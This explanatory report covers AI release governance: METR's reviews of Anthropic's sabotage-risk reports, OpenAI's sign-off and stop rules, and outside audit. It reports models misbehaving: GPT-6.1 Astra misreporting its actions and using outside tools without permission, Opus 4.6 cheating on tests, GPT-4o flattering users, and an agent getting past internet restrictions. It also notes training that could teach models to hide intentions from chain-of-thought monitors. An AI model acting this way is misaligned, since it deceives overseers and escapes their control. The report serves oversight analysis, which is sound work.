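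METR wrote two versions of its review and recommends the original, which covers the risk report as Anthropic first sent it (METR, 2026). The updated version drops two objections because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest". METR had received only summaries of the five conversations but saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

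METR recorded no critical objections, mainly because it had other evidence. It had measured Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also lowered METR's estimate of the risk, though not by enough on its own.

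But the months of public use can't justify the original finding, because they came after the release. Someone deciding in February had the survey, the tests that Opus 4.6 had mostly passed, and Anthropic's internal records, which showed the model failing many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would find straightforward. Those records were arguably better evidence than the survey, since they described what the model did rather than what people expected. Anthropic's system card covered them in one short paragraph with no numbers.

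### What fifteen "no" answers can show

Suppose that the 15 people who answered no were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff. If a share $p$ of all staff would say yes, the chance that 15 randomly chosen people all say no is $(1-p)^{15}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

So even a unanimous result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 18% of staff believing the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Counting the same survey differently raises this bound.

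| How to count the answers | Share saying yes | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after the follow-up, leaving out the missing one | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Answers after the follow-up, treating the missing one as yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Original answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Anthropic chose the participants deliberately, so the true uncertainty may be larger than these figures show. A bound of 5% would require 59 randomly chosen respondents who all said no, and a bound of 1% would require 299.

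These figures give the share of people who hold an opinion, not the probability that the model has the capability. The result would be 15 noes whether all 15 people thought the chance was 1% or 40%, although a developer would hardly call a 40% chance "very low". METR therefore recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely" (under 1%) or letting people enter any percentage.

A larger sample wouldn't fix errors that the staff share. They use similar tools, talk to one another and may all underestimate what better scaffolding could achieve. Suppose that each person's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ estimates then has a standard deviation of

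$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the average of 16 estimates is off by about 5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 14.6 points, and asking 160 people instead only reduces this to 14.2. METR was probably right to treat the small sample as less of a problem than the staff's ability to judge.

### How well experts judge AI in their own field

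METR's doubts about that ability come partly from a randomised trial it ran in 2025, in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. They misjudged this even though they knew the work well and had just done it.

Those developers overrated AI, whereas the worry about Anthropic's survey is that staff might have underrated it. If staff shared the developers' bias, their "no" answers would be more credible. But judging whether a tool saved time today is different from judging what it could do after three months of engineering, and people might be too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other. The trial also used AI tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than Opus 4.6. The trial is a good reason to check such judgements against measurements, but it can't show which way the 16 employees were wrong, if they were.

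Another reason for caution is that their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Some of this range may reflect real differences between jobs, but nobody measured how much. The choice of respondents also matters. Earlier surveys of Anthropic's heaviest users produced higher estimates, while employees in another Anthropic study reported an average gain of about 50%.

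METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of a model they had not used much. For example, in the test of low-level code in the table above, the best result with Anthropic's standard scaffold was a 190-fold speedup, and an experimental scaffold more than doubled it. An employee who had only used the standard scaffold would have had little basis for predicting the higher result, but employees had to make this kind of prediction in the survey.

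Forecasts like these would improve if people learned how accurate their earlier ones were. The three months in the survey ended in May 2026, but nobody can score the answers properly because "under 50%" is too vague, and the available evidence of what happened is too. The public use that reassured METR shows that Opus 4.6 had not visibly automated a whole field of research, but that would be much harder than doing one junior person's job. There is also no evidence that anyone spent those months seriously trying to build the scaffolding the question described.

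### What later findings relied on

Anthropic kept using the survey for a time. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later and much more capable model, it surveyed 18 people, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that model's assessment. The model exceeded the best human performance on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the tasks could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

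The threshold had also changed. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches it if it can substitute for an entire set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, such as by doubling the pace. The second criterion covers the possibility that METR had said was missing from the February argument. The new threshold also makes the old survey question less useful. A no would still be informative, because a model that can't replace one entry-level researcher can't replace a whole staff. But a yes wouldn't show that the model had reached the threshold, and neither answer would show how fast AI was progressing.

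Estimates of personal productivity aren't enough to establish the pace of progress either. Anthropic thinks that making researchers about four times as productive would less than double the pace, because research effort has diminishing returns. If the pace grew with the square root of researchers' output, a fourfold gain in output would exactly double it, so Anthropic must think returns diminish faster than that. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of both the productivity gain and how quickly returns diminish.

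The company's next risk report, in August 2026, drew on more kinds of evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says the report still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the report's measurements show progress growing faster than linearly, but at less than double the pace before AI assistance.

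The August report also measures how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On Anthropic's general capabilities index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and not for general use. He could be right, but the two measures would lead to quite different conclusions about how close the threshold is. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is also a reason not to read too much into differences of a few points.

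Anthropic's more recent automation index replaces some human judgement by having the company's own models rate how much of its AI research they are leading. The models can rate far more work than 16 people could remember. But if a model tends to overlook human help, its ratings will be too high, and the trend could also be wrong if newer models rate differently. Anthropic could check and correct the index against blind human ratings, as with any other automated grader. It should also re-rate some old work whenever it changes the rating model.

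### A protocol for a staff survey

Surveys can still contribute to a threshold finding, especially for work that is too long or too varied to test automatically. The procedure below adopts METR's recommendations for neutral wording, finer-grained answers, a larger sample and a record of each respondent's access to the model. It also adds checks for the other problems in the February case.

1. **Write the decision rule.** Before anyone answers, record which results would support a finding below the threshold, which would support one above it and which would require more evidence. Include a rule for missing answers.
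2. **Draw the sample at random.** List the technical staff in each field and select some from each, aiming for at least 60 people in total. Record which version of the model each person used, with what tools and for how long.
3. **Give everyone recent experience.** Have each person hand the model three tasks that they would give to a new entry-level colleague, using the best scaffolding available. Keep the transcripts.
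4. **Ask for percentages.** A neutral title such as "Survey on model capabilities" is enough, and the person running the survey should have no stake in the release date.
5. **Freeze the first answers.** Any follow-up should use the same written questions for everyone, or for a random sample of people on both sides. Publish the answers from before and after.
6. **Test the respondents' judgement.** Ask them to predict the results of tasks that the model has not yet attempted, then run those tasks.
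7. **Report the whole distribution.** Show answers by field and by experience with the model, along with the number of people who didn't answer.

The main question could read: "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that by 1 March this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher in your field, with no more help than that person would get? Assume that a team of three engineers spends the time until then improving its tools." This wording fixes the date, the job, the amount of help and the effort spent on improvements, which respondents might otherwise imagine differently. A separate question should ask how much faster the respondent's field would progress if the model did most of the work but people still set its direction.

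Suppose that 57 of 60 people answer and two of them give a figure above 50%. If the organisation leaves out the three missing answers, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 11% of staff would give such a figure. If it counts all three as above 50%, the bound rises to about 17%. Counting them this way, the organisation can meet a decision rule that requires a bound below 15% only by getting some of the missing answers, so it has good reason to pursue them before closing the survey.

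The test of judgement affects how much weight the survey deserves. Suppose respondents predict, on average, that the model will complete 4 of 10 new tasks, and it completes 7. Their answers about the threshold are then probably too low, and the organisation should not use them to rule out that the model could reach it. If the predictions are close, the survey is more credible, although a set of short tasks can't fully show how well people judge a job that lasts for months. To check that, the organisation would have to keep the respondents' percentages, have a team build the improved tools, and compare the percentages with what the model can do on 1 March.

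## Who signs, who can overrule, and what counts as a reason to stop

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive, who can release a model against the advice of the group that reviewed the evidence. The leading developers' written rules mostly cover who reads the evidence and who decides, and are much vaguer about which results should stop a release.

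### Sign-off at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A release goes through up to six steps:

1. Staff run automated evaluations and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments.
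2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by experts or an outside assessment.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests or finds the safeguards insufficient.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
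6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may end the review at the second step, without asking experts to probe the model.

The group can't block a release by withholding its opinion, because the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive or a designate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A chair who objects to a launch may therefore depend for reappointment on the person they are opposing.

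The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, wants OpenAI to end this power to override the group. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI a C for governance and accountability, compared with a B for Anthropic and a C− for Google DeepMind. OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly. The reason given in the framework for this power is that the group should not be able to "filibuster". That is a good reason to give the group a deadline, but a weaker one for letting an executive act against advice the group has already given.

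There is still a case for leaving the decision with one executive, who can then be held responsible for it. The board is supposed to check that person, but it can reverse only decisions it knows about. The framework gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but doesn't require anyone to tell it when the chief executive rejects a recommendation. Automatically notifying the committee before release would strengthen this check without giving the group that makes the recommendations a veto.

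OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must now write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. A later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions has occurred, which is much easier than reconstructing what the signatory had assumed. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks.

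### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the release decision to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to release a model, they had to send their decision and the capability report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose the company's directors. This requirement gave the board a chance to intervene before release, which OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, so later decisions fall under the newer text.

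At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The passage gives three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so it doesn't specify which of them must agree or what happens if they disagree. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of the company's executives, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

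Companies' promises to stop have also weakened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and found conditions for halting a release in nine and for halting development in eight. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

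OpenAI's framework has had a clause of this kind since 2025. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. The clause makes some sense, since one company's restraint achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere. But it means a model can be released even if a reviewer finds its safeguards inadequate by the original standard.

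### What OpenAI changed in 2026

When capabilities reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached this level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads stopped, while some continued in environments that met new, stricter requirements. OpenAI wrote those requirements, so it also controlled when the halt could end. It was meanwhile rewriting the whole framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

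A more concrete rule applies to security alerts during training and testing. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so uncertainty counts as a reason to stop. The rule would probably have required on-call staff to pause the run that they allowed to continue in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

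In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from its scores.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

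A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model can't affect outside computers. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the sandbox has no internet connection and that a monitor would detect an escape, each with its own evidence. A reviewer looks for claims that the evidence doesn't support and routes to harm that the argument leaves out. In this format, finding no sign of danger counts for little unless the developer can show that its tests would have found one.

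The proposal would also have several senior leaders review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. They would include the research lead or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Leaders responsible for a run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That should encourage them to take the safety case seriously, but it could also discourage them from reporting small incidents.

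Giving more people a veto stops more unsafe runs, but also more safe ones. Suppose that each of three leaders would object to 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones, and that their judgements are independent. At least one would object to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, of the unsafe runs, and to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the safe ones. In practice, all three would read the same safety case, so they would often miss the same faults and stop fewer than 94% of the unsafe runs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. Technical staff may also have seen evidence that isn't in the safety case.

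He raises two other problems. A safety case based on a list of known risks can miss one that nobody listed. And OpenAI's guidelines, in his reading, don't count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident if something prevents it or the model gives up. A developer that counts only successful attempts may learn about a dangerous tendency too late.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, a less definite role than the group has under the 2025 framework.

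Stopping a run has also become faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. With a control this fast, most of the delay in an emergency would come from people deciding whether to use it.

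OpenAI's leaders have since proposed stop rules for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would set the limits using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

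### Releasing GPT-4o despite testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

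The update had done well in offline evaluations, which are tests run before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good results. It chose to release the model and later called this the wrong decision.

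Some testers were concerned about changes in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged flattery during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before but had no pre-release test for it, so the favourable test results were poor evidence about the testers' concerns. The favourable user trial was poor evidence too, because people tend to like being flattered, at least at first.

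The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because flattery fell outside all three fields it tracks. OpenAI had published the new version ten days earlier, and that version also moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. An organisation can follow its sign-off procedure for catastrophic risks exactly and still release a model with an obvious fault of another kind.

OpenAI then changed its launch rule, committing to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block the launch. A qualitative concern could now stop a release even when user trials looked good, but the rule set no threshold for how strong that concern had to be.

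### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fullest account of the evidence comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

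The Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The public accounts don't show who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group gave a recommendation. Under the 2025 framework, the decision would belong to the chief executive or a designate. Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

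These accounts don't include test scores or a limit that the model exceeded, so an outsider can't tell whether a rule required the decision or an executive exercised judgement. The decision could still have followed from the framework, which lets OpenAI argue that a highly capable model is safe partly because it reliably follows instructions and stays within them. A model that exceeds its permissions undermines that argument.

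Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical way to spot a problem, because evaluators can run the same tests on both. But it is risky as the only standard. If the rule allows each release to score two points lower than the last, scores can fall ten points over five releases without breaking it. A fixed minimum score would prevent this.

The GPT-4o testers had an impression that conflicted with the measurements, whereas the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had measurements that supported their concerns. The second case is therefore an encouraging sign of how OpenAI responds to bad test results, but it can't show that testers' impressions alone would now stop a launch. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so skipping a version probably hurt it less than usual.

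### When a doubt should outweigh a good score

A reviewer's doubt is evidence, and its strength depends on how often that reviewer has doubts about models that turn out to be fine. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault. The tests pass 95% of sound updates but also 60% of faulty ones, because they don't measure the faulty behaviour directly. Expert testers express doubt about 10% of sound updates and 60% of faulty ones. If the tests and the testers err independently, the odds that an update is faulty after it passes the tests and the testers express doubt are

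$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.10} \approx 0.20$$

which is a probability of about 17%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation (the update has passed its tests) | Chance that it is faulty |
|---|---|
| Testers have no doubts | 1.5% |
| Testers have doubts | 17% |
| Testers have doubts, but only 5% of faulty updates pass the tests | 1.6% |
| Testers have doubts, but they doubt half of all sound updates | 3.8% |

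So a good score should override a reviewer's doubt if the test measures what the reviewer is worried about, or if the reviewer worries about nearly everything. GPT-4o's scores didn't clearly meet either condition. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it didn't report in its post how often the same testers had been wrong about earlier models.

Whether to delay also depends on the costs. If $p$ is the chance of a fault, $s$ the chance that a delay would find and fix it, $H$ the harm from releasing a faulty model and $D$ the cost of delay, then waiting is worthwhile when

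$$p \times s \times H > D$$

Suppose releasing a system with a fault would do ten times as much harm as delaying it. If a delay is certain to find the fault, waiting makes sense when the chance of a fault is above 10%, so 17% is enough. If a delay would find the fault only half the time, the chance has to be above 20%, so at 17% the organisation should release. Repeating the same tests would therefore achieve little, but spending a few days writing a test for the behaviour that bothers the reviewer could be well worthwhile. If the fault would do a hundred times as much harm as the delay, even the 1.5% chance in the first row justifies waiting, as long as the extra work has at least a two-in-three chance of finding the fault.

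Nobody will know these numbers exactly before a launch, but an organisation can collect some of them. It can ask each tester to write a verdict before seeing the scores, describing the behaviour that concerns them, an example of it and a test that would change their mind. It can also record which doubts later proved correct. If the signatory releases the model without running the suggested test, they should write down why.

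### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Companies have written most of the rules so far for themselves, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

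The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to act on. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

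Being aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could warn users about automation bias without showing that they resist it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether requiring awareness is enough. They argue that the law focuses on providers even though the setting where people use a system also causes the bias. They want technical standards to draw on current research.

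The article doesn't normally apply to a developer's review of its own model before release. General-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and an automated grader isn't a high-risk system merely because a release decision depends on it. Evaluators can still adopt the article's requirements, especially the authority to override and to stop.

Its high-risk obligations have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026 for most listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

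### Green's case against requiring oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that requiring it can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argues that the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, blame falls on that person instead of on those who built or bought the system.

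The argument applies fairly well to AI evaluations. A developer might defend a faulty benchmark by pointing out that experts reviewed the results. The signatory who saw only a score of 42% could then take the blame for ambiguous guidance on 20 questions they had never read.

One reply is that people fail as overseers under particular conditions, which organisations can change. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The signatory with the 42% has the power but lacks the information. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, and proposes institutions that keep them in check, for instance through collective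 decisions and limited terms. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has one-year terms, but these do little to make it independent because the executives it advises control reappointment.

The experiments on human-AI combinations also count against a general version of Green's first objection, because people improved on the AI's answers when they were better at the task than the AI. But an organisation has to show that its reviewers are better at the task, which is close to what Green proposes. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. For a developer, the equivalent would be to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before citing their review as a safeguard.

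### The case for internal audit

A board that learns about safety only from executives can't easily tell whether the sign-off rules work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) recommends employing internal auditors, as other large companies commonly do. These employees check whether the company's risk management is adequate and effective. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

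Schuett draws on a model with three lines of defence. The first is the teams building a product, the second is specialists who advise and challenge them on risk, and the third is internal audit, which gives the board assurance about the other two. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles the second line, since it advises the people who decide. An internal auditor would check whether the process for deciding on each model could be trusted, and would leave the decisions to others.

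For example, an auditor could pick ten past releases and trace each headline figure back to the transcripts. They could also compare the first draft of each report with the version the signatory read, to see whether any doubts had been dropped. In the GPT-4o case, this would have shown whether the person who approved the launch knew what the testers had said. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

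Complaints from inside a company would give auditors a place to start. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and wrote that it was not taking the care he believed was needed as it moved from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. One former employee's account can't show how common the problem was, but an auditor with access to the records could check how long reviewers had for each launch and how often executives overruled them.

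Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last limit is serious for AI evaluations, because few people have the skills and most of them already work on the models. Internal auditors are also employees, which is one reason to have outsiders examine the same records.

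## Bringing in outside reviewers

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for their jobs, so they can question assumptions that staff share and tell the public what they find. The value of their work depends largely on what they can see, how long they have, what they may publish and who pays them.

These terms have changed a lot for METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement on the Alignment Forum, asked people not to describe METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and could publish criticism that the company could not veto.

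### A question that changed Anthropic's report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk very low but not negligible. After about ten weeks of work, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had read the unredacted report, a critique of it by an internal Anthropic team and some unpublished test data.

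METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its own conclusion would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning without giving them up, which would make monitoring that reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

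METR could not directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test the checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

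One interview is a weak check. Suppose ten employees know the relevant facts and two of them know that an answer is wrong. A reviewer who interviews one of the ten at random has a 20% chance of reaching someone who could correct it. Interviewing five raises the chance to 78%. If the company chooses whom the reviewer meets, the chance could be zero.

### What METR disputed about Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, Anthropic revised its report, and METR updated the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputes two important parts of the report's argument.

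The first concerns Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests meant to show whether the model had harmful goals. Many of the tests used scenarios that the model might have recognised as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own tests of software skills, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way in both models. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from such an assessment.

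The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, since it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on harmful goals arising from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training could also produce them. In the other, METR asked Anthropic to state more clearly, and ideally in a testable form, which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommends the first. Readers can compare the two to see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed and which it left.

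METR also asked more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers revealed flaws in the evidence. An automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested these were no worse than the rest. Anthropic disclosed problems with an experiment on how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than reported, which slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability. But the problems also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

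Like METR's later review of the staff survey, this one came after the release of Opus 4.6 and based some of its confidence on the model's public use. An outside review can come before sign-off only if the reviewer gets the evidence while the developer is still gathering it.

### The end of Anthropic's veto

METR wrote its March review under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor point.

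Even an occasional veto can distort what the public learns. Suppose reviewers would report a serious problem in 20 of 100 reviews, and developers block half of those 20. The public then sees 90 reviews, of which 10 are critical, or 11% instead of 20%. Anthropic had reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared.

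OpenAI had a similar power in June 2026, when METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but a communications team also looks after the company's reputation, so its approval is harder to justify.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed in October. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. It made METR an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require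 narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object |
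| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Starting with a small project is sensible, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by setting the conditions for moving up a level in advance and excluding the evaluator's verdict from them.

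The third level still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (its internal design). Excluding the architecture could matter for safety. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens, which might let it reason in ways that a monitor couldn't read. A reviewer who can't examine the architecture may have to accept the company's answer to that question.

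Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. Outside reviewers can also be targets for thieves, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident.

Information a competitor would want can also be evidence about risk. The point METR reworded in March was about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR thought the changes might be large enough that the older model's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about the newer one. Readers can't check this judgement because they don't know what the changes were.

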